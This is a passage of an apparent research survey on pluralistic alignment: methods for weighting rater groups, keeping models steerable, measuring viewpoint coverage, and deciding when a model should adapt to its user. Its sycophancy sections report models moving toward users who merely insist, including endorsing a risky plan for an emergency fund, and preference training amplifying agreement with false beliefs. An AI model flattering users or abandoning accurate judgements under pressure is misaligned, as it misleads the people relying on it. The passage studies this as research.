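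When a model adapts only to needs that users disclose, users have to do most of the work. They have to know what they need, which people without a diagnosis may not, and be willing to tell a company. Wohn and colleagues propose that disclosure should be voluntary, informed, reversible, specific and not burdensome, and they point out that the last two conflict. A more precise description helps a model meet the user's needs but takes longer to write. NDBench's most effective prompt contained a seven-part profile and four sets of instructions. Someone who can't start an overdue report may also put off writing a prompt like that.

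## Which training methods keep a model adaptable?

Of the methods researchers have tested, Spectrum Tuning has the best evidence for keeping a model steerable, but the resulting models are worse general assistants than ordinary chat models. Other methods change how training weighs different groups of raters, set a target for how often each view appears, or add components around a finished model. Reweighting groups and setting targets mainly change a model's defaults, and their developers haven't tested whether these methods preserve in-context steerability.

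### Changing how training weighs groups

Suppose 80% of users eat meat and 20% are vegan, and the model can't tell which a given user is. Meat-eaters rate roast chicken 10 out of 10 and lentil curry 5. Vegans rate the chicken 0 and the curry 10. The right mix of suggestions depends on the developers' goal.

| Goal | Chicken | Curry | Meat-eaters' average rating | Vegans' average rating | Overall average |
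|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average rating | 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 33% | 67% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Shares proportional to group size | 80% | 20% | 9 | 2 | 7.6 |

Ordinary RLHF with strong optimization would produce a model that suggests chicken every time. A model that adapted its suggestions to what users said they eat would get a rating of 10 from every user.

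Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, aim for the best result for the worst-off group. They start with several reward models, one for each group they expect to find. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. Developers therefore don't need to know who belongs to which group, though they do need to know which comparisons came from the same person. They then train the chat model on the objective

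$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. Before each update, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward, and the update then raises that group's reward.

*MPO* (2025), which proposes another way to combine preferences, relates this objective to a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with weights chosen to make the best achievable average as low as possible. For the two dinners, the weights are 67% for meat-eaters and 33% for vegans, so vegans count for more than their 20% share of the population.

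In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This problem is easier than the one with the two dinners, because the majority didn't care about length and so gave nothing up.

Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, on choices made by GPT-4 simulating users with opposed preferences. When one group outnumbered the other by 10 to 1, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows, for three pairs of groups, how often each group would prefer the trained chat model's answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B.

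| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, first group 10 times as large | 54–56% | 45–46% |
| One reward model, groups of equal size | 54–56% | 52–54% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 55–58% | 56–60% |

Training with one reward model and a 10 to 1 split left the minority slightly worse off than before training. MaxMin-RLHF did much better for that group, but its two reward models appear to have learned from an even mix of users. It is fairer to compare it with a single reward model and groups of equal size. In that comparison, the second group gained only 2 to 8 points. Each comparison used 50 test requests, so differences this small could be due to chance.

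MaxMin-RLHF also requires developers to choose the number of groups and train a reward model for each. A tiny group that is hard to please can then determine which responses everyone gets. If 1% of users gave every dish except plain rice a 0, the model would have to suggest plain rice often.

For proportional shares, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, use pooled comparisons without any information about who made them. They define a group as everybody who ranks the same answer first. Pooled comparisons don't reveal how large each group is, but they do set an upper limit. If curry beats chicken in only 20% of comparisons, at most 20% of raters can have curry as their favourite. The limit for answer $y_i$, written $u_i$, is its lowest win rate against any other answer, and the model gives each answer a share in proportion to its limit:

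$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

For the two dinners, the limits are 80% and 20%, so the shares are exactly proportional. Now suppose the menu also includes a bean chilli that both groups rank second. It beats chicken 20% of the time and curry 80% of the time, so its limit is 20%, although it is nobody's favourite. The model would suggest chicken 67% of the time, and curry and chilli about 17% each. (If both groups rated the chilli 7, the worst-off rule would suggest it every time, since 7 is better than 6.7.)

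No algorithm can fully correct this error because, as Kim and colleagues show, populations with different favourites can produce identical comparisons. Their method does limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group's favourite can't get a share above the midpoint between the group's true size and 100%, however its members answer. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, that limit is 60%.

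Like preference matching, the method gives up some average satisfaction to achieve proportionality. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF. But RLHF never recommended some groups' favourites, while the proportional method recommended every group's favourite at least 49% as often as the group's size would justify.

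The benefits were smaller for language models. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on simulated preferences among ten colours, the worst-served group's favourite appeared at only 9% of the proportional rate with the new method and 0% with DPO. The rates were 14% with the new method and 13% with DPO when two groups wanted answers at different levels of expertise, and 50% and 38% when they wanted different styles. The new method takes about as much computation as RLHF and more than DPO.

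### Setting a target for each perspective

A developer may want a mix of views that doesn't depend on how many raters hold each one. Recognition tuning doesn't provide this, since it restores steerability but is meant to leave a one-sided default in place. Dierking and colleagues therefore propose stance-distribution matching, which adds a penalty to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{\pi}\,\|\,q\big)$$

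The developer chooses $q$, the target share for each perspective. The actual share, $p^{\pi}$, is the total probability of all the answers that express that perspective. A smaller $\eta$ makes the new penalty stronger.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective differs from the ordinary RLHF policy only in how often each perspective appears:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{RLHF}}(y\mid x)\times\frac{p^{*}(s)}{p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)}$$

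Here $s$ is the perspective that answer $y$ expresses, and $p^{*}(s)$ and $p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)$ are that perspective's shares under the new policy and under RLHF. The multiplier is the same for every answer that expresses $s$, because the new penalty depends only on the perspectives' total shares. Changing the odds between two vegan dishes would lower the RLHF objective without reducing the penalty, so the best vegan suggestion under RLHF remains the best.

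The new shares are a compromise between the RLHF shares and the target:

$$p^{*}(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

Suppose ordinary RLHF suggests meat dishes 95% of the time and vegan dishes 5% of the time, and the developer's target is 50/50. If alpha ($\alpha$) is 0.5, the formula multiplies the square roots of the RLHF share and the target. This gives √(0.95 × 0.5) = 0.689 for meat and √(0.05 × 0.5) = 0.158 for vegan dishes. Dividing each by their total, 0.847, gives about 81% meat and 19% vegan. The table splits the same shares into individual dishes.

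| Suggestion | Under ordinary RLHF | Multiplier | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roast chicken | 57% | 0.86 | 48.8% |
| Steak | 38% | 0.86 | 32.5% |
| Lentil curry | 4% | 3.73 | 14.9% |
| Bean chilli | 1% | 3.73 | 3.7% |

Chicken is still 1.5 times as likely as steak, and curry is still four times as likely as chilli.

A strong enough penalty also keeps a minority view from vanishing as reward optimization gets stronger. Suppose every meat dish earns 0.20 more reward than every vegan one, and the target is a 50/50 split. Under ordinary RLHF, the share of meat dishes approaches 100% as beta grows. With the penalty at an eta of 1, it approaches only 55%. With a weaker penalty, at an eta of 50, it would still exceed 99.9%.

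Dierking and colleagues' practical version departs from this theory. One judge model decides which prompts involve a given disagreement, and another rates each of the model's replies on the seven-point scale used in the steering experiments. The algorithm tallies about the last 256 ratings and rewards replies whose ratings are rarer in that tally than in the target. Because the tally pools ratings across prompts, a model can match the target by always giving one side on some questions and the other side on the rest, so a user who repeats one question might never see a second view.

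In a preliminary evaluation, Dierking and colleagues ran the method twice, each time rewarding one side of a CDEval dimension and setting a target for a second dimension. In one run, the share of Llama 3's default answers favouring competition over care rose from 43% to 97%, as intended, and the divergence between its answers about hierarchy and the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the other run, the divergence for individual freedom versus group loyalty fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the model gave fewer neutral answers.

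That second improvement partly reflects a questionable target. Both targets gave balanced replies zero weight, so fairly presenting both sides counted against the model. Such targets can improve distributional pluralism while reducing Overton pluralism. Dierking and colleagues also did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

### Changing the training task

*Spectrum Tuning* proposes a post-training method of the same name, which trains a base model to infer a source of answers from a few examples, the same skill the paper tests. The method relies mostly on the choice of training examples, as does teaching dialect matching with calibrated accommodation pairs.

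Suppose the training data includes a week of one person's dinners. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a task, which consists of a description ("what this person cooked each day") and a set of questions and answers ("Monday?", "lentil soup").
2. Shuffle the questions and answers, because their order shouldn't matter.
3. Write out the description, followed by the questions and answers in their new order. Leave the description out 20% of the time.
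4. Have the model predict each answer from everything before it, and adjust its weights to make the real answers more probable. Predicting the description or the questions earns nothing, and neither does predicting the first answer when the description is missing.
5. Go through the data only once.

For a sequence that includes its description, training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi\big(y_k \mid z,\, x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1},\, x_k\big)$$

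where $z$ is the description and $x_k$ and $y_k$ are the questions and answers. To predict the first answer, the model has only the description, so the best it can do is spread its probability over everything a person might plausibly cook. By the fifth answer it has seen four dinners, and if none contained meat, it should shift its probability toward vegetarian dishes. Training on each sequence only once discourages the model from memorising particular answers, which would make it overconfident.

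The researchers trained versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 39,000 sequences, then tested them on tasks from data sources not used in training. This table averages the results over the three model families.

| Measure | Base model | Ordinary chat model | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on multiple-choice steering tasks (Spectrum Tuning = 1) | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
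| Accuracy on the same tasks (Spectrum Tuning = 1) | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Distance from target distributions (lower is better) | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, from a description alone | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| The same, with three examples added | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

Spectrum Tuning mostly matches the base model's steerability and sometimes exceeds it. In 15 multiple-choice comparisons with base models, its accuracy was about the same in ten, better in three and worse in two. Its loss was lower in 14 of the 15, so it improved the probabilities models assigned to people's answers more than it improved the accuracy of their top answers. On free-text tasks, it matched the base model in 28 comparisons, beat it in four and did worse in one.

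On the World Values Survey, Spectrum Tuning raised Qwen's accuracy to 44.3%, about three points above its base model's, while Llama's accuracy matched its base model's at 41.7%. Gemma's calibration error was 0.6 percentage points, compared with 22 for the chat version.

Spectrum tuning helped most with producing varied answers from a description alone, and the tuned models gave many answers that were both valid and distinct. Post-training can therefore teach a model to follow a description without narrowing its range of answers this much.

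Further experiments tested which parts of the method matter. When prompted with a description, models trained in the same format on questions with one right answer gave 12.7 distinct answers, compared with 21.8 for models trained on an equal amount of Spectrum Suite data. Training the model to predict only the first answer in each sequence, which is close to ordinary SFT, reduced the number of distinct answers it gave when shown examples. Starting from chat models instead of base models worked nearly as well as the standard method, with an average loss of 1.08 on the steering tasks. Much of what models lose in ordinary post-training therefore seems recoverable.

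The method's main drawback is that it produces a less useful assistant. On general capability tests, the Spectrum-tuned models did about as well as their base models and generally worse than the chat versions. When people rated Gemma's answers to open-ended requests, the Spectrum-tuned version gave more distinct usable answers than the base and chat versions on one set of 100 prompts. On another set it did no better than the base version, and it often ignored requirements such as "in five words". The researchers suggest combining the method with ordinary post-training, but they say the two goals may conflict so much that developers will need separate models. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* describes a later system, built on Spectrum Tuning, that predicts individuals' subjective judgments better than earlier methods.

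### Adding parts around a model

A developer can also leave a chat model unchanged and have other models supply the perspectives it tends to omit. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) does this with small "community models", each fine-tuned on text from one community. Its main experiments used six community models, trained on left-wing, centrist and right-wing news and social media. Each community model comments on the user's question, and how a larger model uses these comments depends on the kind of pluralism wanted.

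| Kind of pluralism | What the larger model does with the comments |
|---|---|
| Overton | Summarises them all in one reply |
| Steerable | Picks the comment that best fits the requested attribute and bases its reply on it |
| Distributional | Works out its answer probabilities once for each comment, then averages them using each community's share of the population |

Across six larger models, the system increased replies' coverage of relevant values by an average of 68.5%. Asking the models for diverse perspectives didn't reliably help, and often produced a formulaic "on one hand, on the other". To test steerability, the researchers asked models to give the most common answer to a survey question among a particular group of Americans. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.4%, and Llama 2 13B's from 44.8% to 50.8%. The system worked better with chat models than with their base versions,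 because the larger model has to follow instructions about how to use the comments.

Modular Pluralism's range depends on which communities have a model. Steerability improved most for political parties, probably because the community models had learned from political text. Adding a community takes fewer resources than retraining the larger model, but every question requires running several models. The extra models may not be necessary for Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained single models to cover several perspectives in one reply, and their replies covered more perspectives than Modular Pluralism's under several automatic scoring methods.

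In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use few-shot comparative regression to choose replies that suit a particular user. They describe the user with numbers from 0 to 1, such as how much weight the user gives to care or authority. A language model scores all the candidate replies side by side on one attribute at a time, after reading five similar examples with their correct scores, and writes its reasoning before each score. The system then calculates which reply's scores are closest to the user's numbers and chooses that reply.

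Suppose a user's profile is 1 for care and 0 for authority. Reply A scores 0.8 for care and 0.6 for authority, while reply B scores 0.5 and 0.1. The distance from the profile to A is √(0.2² + 0.6²), or 0.63, and the distance to B is √(0.5² + 0.1²), or 0.51, so the system chooses B. A model that chose without calculating these distances might choose A because it sounds more caring.

Adams and colleagues found that models told to follow a profile had trouble with low values, such as a preference for less detail, because their training favours high ones. Using arithmetic to make the final choice reduced this bias. In a test with two possible replies, where guessing would be right half the time, this method raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 57.2% with an ordinary prompt to 68.4%. On moral questions, it raised accuracy only from 54.8% to 58.9%.

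This method was the slowest of those Adams and colleagues compared, partly because each attribute needs its own prompt, although the system can reuse the scores for other users. It also only selects among existing replies. If every suggested dinner contains meat, a vegan user won't get a suitable one, whatever their profile. Zhang and colleagues' method of generating deliberately different candidates could help with that. Another limitation is that few users could describe themselves accurately as a list of numbers.

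### How much of the range current models cover

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight chat models represent the range of reasonable views. Their study used 60 questions and 1,208 participants representative of the US population. A model's score depends on how many of the distinct viewpoints its replies represent, with 1 meaning all of them. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Even DeepSeek V3, which scored highest, left out more viewpoints than it covered.

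A neutral tone doesn't ensure that a reply covers different viewpoints. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate language models, reports a moderate negative correlation between the benchmark's scores and political neutrality. A reply can avoid taking sides by saying little about what either side believes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models covered fewer viewpoints once a user revealed their own belief.

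The benchmark tested only finished chat models, so these low scores don't show that post-training reduced coverage. Post-training may even increase coverage. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that replies after post-training were longer and combined information that the base model would have spread over several answers. On this account, much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from removing unhelpful text and putting several answers into one.

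Training a model to maximise coverage alone would also be risky, since it could raise its score by listing positions that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring validity as well:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{views in the reply that people hold}}{\text{all views that people hold}}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{views in the reply that people hold}}{\text{all views in the reply}}$$

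If people hold five views on a question, and a reply presents two of them plus two invented ones, its coverage is 40% and its validity is 50%. Adding three more invented views would leave coverage unchanged and cut validity to 29%.

### Who counts, and who sets the target

All of these methods depend on decisions that an algorithm can't make, such as how to divide people into groups. If a developer gives equal weight to meat-eaters and vegans, vegans get half of the suggestions. If the developer then splits vegans into those motivated by ethics and those motivated by health, vegans get two-thirds, although nobody's tastes have changed. Wu and Bodhwani warn that equal weighting always has this problem. The worst-off rule has a related problem, because if developers group vegans with everyone else on a restricted diet, that group's average can look acceptable while vegans still get dinners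 they can't eat.

Demographic categories may not be the best way to define groups. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen inferred the values behind people's judgments and clustered raters by those values. The clusters predicted judgments far better than the same number of demographic groups. MaxMin-RLHF also derives its groups from the data. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that a cluster can predict choices well without corresponding to any real community, so it may be unclear whom a developer is protecting.

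Someone also has to choose the target distribution. A 50/50 split between meat and vegan dishes would greatly over-represent vegans in most countries, while a proportional split would give most vegans a meat dish by default. A model can also come close to its target and still omit a view entirely. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three different answers, and a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose. Dierking and colleagues leave the choice of targets to future work, and treat deciding which principles should govern a model as separate from the technical problem of making the model follow them.

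Proportional methods still have a target, which is the mix of preferences among the raters, and the raters may differ from the users. For example, the 40 or so contractors OpenAI used for InstructGPT were not a sample of the people who would later use ChatGPT. If a developer's raters include no vegans, then maximising the average rating, protecting the worst-off group and giving every group its proportional share all produce the same model, one that always suggests chicken.

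## When should a model not adapt to its user?

A model should not tailor to its user the facts it states, its honest judgement of a plan, or its refusal to help with serious harm. It can adapt most other behaviour if the user has asked for the change or made the need clear. Some objections to adaptation hold even when the user's wishes are fully known, while others apply only when the model has to guess them.

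### The case for one norm

The strongest argument for treating all users the same concerns serious harm. A model usually can't check what people tell it about themselves. If it gave instructions for making a nerve agent to anyone who claimed to be a chemist, people who wanted the instructions would claim to be chemists.

Treating all users the same also protects people who ask factual questions. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' test, Claude 3 Opus adapted to a less educated Iranian user by giving less accurate science answers, which no user would want.

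A model that follows one norm for all users is easier to test. If a model's behaviour depends on ten yes-or-no facts about the user, testers must consider 1,024 kinds of user for every question. With one norm, an outsider can repeat a question and compare the answer with what the developer promised. A developer is also easier to hold to account for an answer that everybody gets than for one that only a single user saw.

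The last argument is that users should be treated equally. A model should apply the same standard to two people who ask whether they are underpaid. If its advice to one of them presumed less ambition, that person could get worse advice for years without either of them finding out.

These are good arguments for giving every user the same facts and protections, but the wording can still differ. A ten-year-old given an explanation written for a doctor may not learn the facts from it. Any mistake in a single norm also affects every user.

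### What to fix and what to let users change

| Conduct | When it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never, whoever asks | Every vegan who asks about vitamin B12 learns that they need fortified foods or a supplement |
| Default | When the user asks | The model suggests roast chicken until the user says they are vegan |
| Follows the user | As soon as the message shows what the user needs | The model answers a question in French in French |

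Whether a model should adapt depends on how likely a wrong guess is and who would be harmed by it. A model that answers in French because the question was in French will rarely be wrong, and the user can correct it in one line. A model that guesses from someone's name or address that they are vegan would often be wrong. A false answer about B12 may go unnoticed until it has damaged the user's health.

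Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, sort model behaviour by who decides on it. The law rules out some personalisation, such as a model that incites genocide. Within the law, each developer sets its own limits, such as whether users can have a model with far-left or far-right values. Users control the rest, including reading level and style. Factual accuracy fits this scheme awkwardly. Falsely telling a vegan that vegetables contain enough B12 is generally not illegal, so accuracy would be left to each developer's discretion, even though the case for it doesn't depend on a company's priorities.

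Some requests involve more than one row of the table. Suppose a parent asks for a week of vegan meals for a one-year-old and adds, "Don't mention supplements." The meals should follow the parent's values, and an adult could reasonably turn off reminders about supplements for their own diet. But the person at risk here is a child, and a lack of B12 can do lasting harm to a young child's development. A sensible reply would include a source of B12 in the plan and explain why once, without lecturing. If the parent refuses to use it, knowing the facts doesn't settle whether the model should keep helping. Further help might lend a dangerous diet some authority, while a refusal might leave the child eating worse.

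### How preference training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a small bias among raters can become a large one in a model.

Suppose a vegan writes, "I eat lots of vegetables, so I'm getting enough B12, right?" Some possible replies agree and others correct the mistake. Raters might slightly favour agreement because it sounds supportive, or because they share the misconception. If an agreeing reply beats a correcting one 55% of the time, the reward model learns a gap of 0.20 in favour of agreement, as it did for chicken over curry. Optimization then amplifies the gap:

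$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree}) = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the starting model agrees, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing and correcting replies, and $Z$ is the average over all replies. At $\beta = 10$, a model that agreed with this user 20% of the time would end up agreeing 65% of the time. A more confident model that agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7%, because $p(1-p)$ is tiny when a model is nearly certain.

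The same reward model can give higher scores to answers that agree with the user, whether that user thinks a tax is too high or too low, even if the raters don't favour either side.

However, the average reward may not favour agreement even when agreement wins most comparisons. The average reward gap depends on the average log odds, so a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If agreement wins 55% of the time in nine pairs of replies but only 1% of the time in a tenth, the average reward favours correction. Strong optimization can still favour agreement if a few agreeing replies have exceptionally high rewards.

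To measure how common this tilt is, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, and picking from a larger number increased it further on those where agreement scored higher. Preference training can therefore reduce sycophancy where raters reward correction, but one model in the study was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than its supervised fine-tuned version.

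Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that agrees with a false belief. In the B12 example, if replies of the same kind all earned the same reward, a penalty of 0.20 would cancel the raters' bias. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. They have not tested this version in training, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. It also does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had.

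Sycophancy is a case where adapting to the user is itself the problem, at least on questions of fact. The user has already stated the belief, so getting better at guessing what users believe wouldn't help. But penalising a model for going along with the user is a remedy only for false beliefs, not for preferences such as being vegan. Penalising it for adapting to a user's diet would damage the steerability that makes it useful.

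Personalised training could make sycophancy worse if it uses each user's ratings of their own conversations. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy increases more when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, since they tend to prefer replies that match their own beliefs. Nobody has tested this conjecture in their paper's setting.

### Pluralist on average, agreeable in person

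Suppose 60 of 100 users support a policy and 40 oppose it, and a model agrees with each of them. Its answers split 60 to 40, just as opinion does, yet no user has heard the other side from the model. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that the usual definitions of pluralism miss this failure because they apply to a model's answers as a set, while each person sees only the answers to their own messages.

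Under one proposal, a model discussing contested values should acknowledge the limits of the view it expresses (scoping), point out conflicts with other reasonable views (signalling), and change its position only for good reasons (repair). In the proposal's example, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency, and the model warns that the money might not be there in an emergency. The user gives no new reason, replying only "Just confirm I should do this," and the model then says that going ahead makes sense.

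Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 such conversations about subjects including health, money and relationships. In each, the user insisted on a view in their second message without adding evidence. They ran all 198 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 with GPT-4o, and three outside annotators coded the replies.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Second reply moved toward the user's view | 73.2% | 81.4% |
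| Changes of position due to pressure alone | 49.1% | 62.3% |
| Changes of position based on reasons | 18.4% | 11.2% |

(The last two rows are shares of the replies in which the model changed its position. The remaining changes were mixed.)

Claude also acknowledged the limits of its view less often under pressure, in 11.6% of second replies compared with 24.7% of first replies. Both models kept their positions most often on questions with checkable facts and changed them most often on personal and professional matters.

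The test probably exaggerates the problem. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving toward them was not always a mistake. The second message never contained a new argument, so the models had little chance to change their minds for a good reason, and the annotators coded ambiguous cases as giving in. The paper also combines the three behaviours into a score from 0 to 1, but Claude's average of 0.21 is hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. A reply that doesn't acknowledge its limits scores zero, so the average should not exceed 0.116 unless the calculation left out many conversations. The simplest and most useful result is that both models usually moved toward a user who merely insisted.

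Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good reason. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that under a strict standard, only published research might count, while under a looser one, lived experience or Indigenous knowledge would too. They suggest reporting scores under several standards, which would show the disagreement but not resolve it.

Their argument counts against adapting at all when a user wants the model's judgement, but much less when the user wants help acting on a decision. A vegan who asks for dinner ideas doesn't need to hear the case for eating meat, and a model that raised it every time would be failing to adapt.

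### Do people want replies in their own dialect?

Imitating a user's dialect can cause offence even when the reply is meant to be friendly. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 letters, posts and messages in ten varieties of English, then asked native speakers to rate the replies. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the style and tone of the message, speakers rated its replies 9% higher for stereotyping and 6% lower for comprehension. They rated GPT-4's imitations higher than GPT-3.5's for comprehension, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean found the exaggerated Singlish "slightly cringeworthy".

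Replying in standard English did not avoid the problem. Without any instruction to imitate, GPT-3.5's replies to speakers of the eight less prestigious varieties were 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than its replies to speakers of standard American and British English. Imitation also increased stereotyping for the standard speakers, so part of the problem may be that these models exaggerated any style they copied. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both now old, and the researchers did not test GPT-4 without the instruction to imitate.

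Many speakers want to choose for themselves whether a model uses their dialect. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a model should use African American English. In most of the seven situations, people tended to favour either standard English throughout or an option to switch. They preferred standard English for email, and were more open to a model automatically matching the user's dialect in text messages.

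Poor imitation was a smaller obstacle than the earlier ratings suggest. Sandoval and colleagues gave three models a few authentic examples of African American English and had 228 Black Americans judge the results. On average, the judges found the models' output about as authentic as transcribed speech, and mostly neither mocking nor offensive. The exception was Llama 3's continuations of tweets, which the judges leaned slightly toward calling mocking.

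Users may not want a model to imitate the way they speak, even if it does so well. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 498 speakers of African American English answered difficult questions about short videos with suggestions from two simulated assistants, one using their dialect and the other standard English. They preferred the assistant that used standard English. They also trusted it slightly more and accepted slightly more of its suggestions. One participant said the dialect version "sounds like a joke", while another said its answers "felt more like me talking". A group of 487 speakers of queer slang had no clear overall preference, although the assistant that used slang gave them a stronger sense of talking to somebody.

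The participants in that experiment had not asked for either style. The researchers chose the dialect based on what participants had said about their identity and speech, as a personalised product might. A model that tried to infer the dialect from a message would often get it wrong, as Oh and colleagues found with Canadian English. These results are therefore mainly evidence against assuming that people who speak a dialect want a machine to use it with them. A model can understand the dialect, reply in standard English by default and switch on request. Kou and colleagues also hold that the speakers should make this choice.

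### The risks of knowing a user well

Kirk and colleagues list benefits of personalisation for individuals and for society. Users could get what they need with fewer prompts, get answers that fit their values, and feel more in control. People whom today's models serve badly because of their dialect or disability might gain the most. But many of the risks come from the same benefits, since people can easily come to depend on a very useful model. The table gives some of the risks they identify, with a possible reply to each.

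| Risk | Possible reply | Would it remain if users stated exactly what they wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling: the model assigns people traits because of where they live or whom they resemble | Use only what users choose to disclose | Mostly no |
| Loss of privacy | Store less and let users delete it | Yes, because stating a need discloses it |
| Effort: people whom the default suits worst have the most to explain | Offer ready-made settings | Yes |
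| Dependency | Don't reward the model for time spent talking to it | Yes |
| Polarisation: users hear only views like their own | Keep facts fixed and raise other views when users ask for a judgement | Yes |

Asking users what they want therefore helps against profiling but does little about polarisation. Kirk and colleagues similarly say that learning from people's behaviour makes profiling and invasions of privacy more likely, while learning from their explicit ratings does more to reinforce their existing tastes. They don't estimate how likely or severe these risks are, so we can't tell from their list whether the benefits outweigh them.

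### Present wishes or settled values?

A user who states their values clearly may still state different ones next month. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the anchoring problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever values the user now states.

Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become. The user is staying with a generous host and asks whether to eat the meat dish on the table. The adviser recalls that the user wants to be a strict vegetarian. The user replies that they don't hold this value.

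The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the start, the user may really have changed their mind, or the user may still believe in vegetarianism and be disowning it because dinner smells good. "I never thought that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer think that" suggests a change of mind, but someone making excuses could say either. An adviser that always defers will help people abandon their goals at the first difficulty, but if it never defers, it will hold them to goals they have outgrown.

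Lang proposes co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user give each other reasons. The adviser might ask what has changed, or mention an earlier occasion when the user found vegetarianism hard and was glad to have kept to it. It should expect a fuller explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one. It can question the user's account but can't overrule the user's decision.

This kind of adviser might help someone with repugnant values pursue them more effectively. Lang replies that developers can exclude the worst values and that users may abandon others under repeated questioning. Users might also come to believe whatever the adviser says about them, so Lang would have it influence people cautiously unless they ask for more. Another objection is that the adviser would shut users in with their own opinions. Lang replies that many people's goals, such as being a better parent,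 lead them back to other people. These replies are plausible for a thoughtful user and a well-built adviser, but weaker for someone isolated and easily led. The reply about questioning also assumes that the model doesn't give way under pressure, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o usually gave way.

The anchoring problem arises mostly from inferring too much from too little evidence. Neither a single meal with meat nor an old questionnaire is reliable evidence of whether a person is still vegetarian. A fixed norm wouldn't solve this, because a model that gave everyone the same advice couldn't respond to either possibility. How much the model should probe depends on what the user has agreed to. Someone who asks an adviser to hold them to a goal has agreed to be questioned about it, but someone who tells an ordinary chatbot "I eat meat again" should get the recipe without being questioned.

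## What does liberal neutrality ask of a model's designers?

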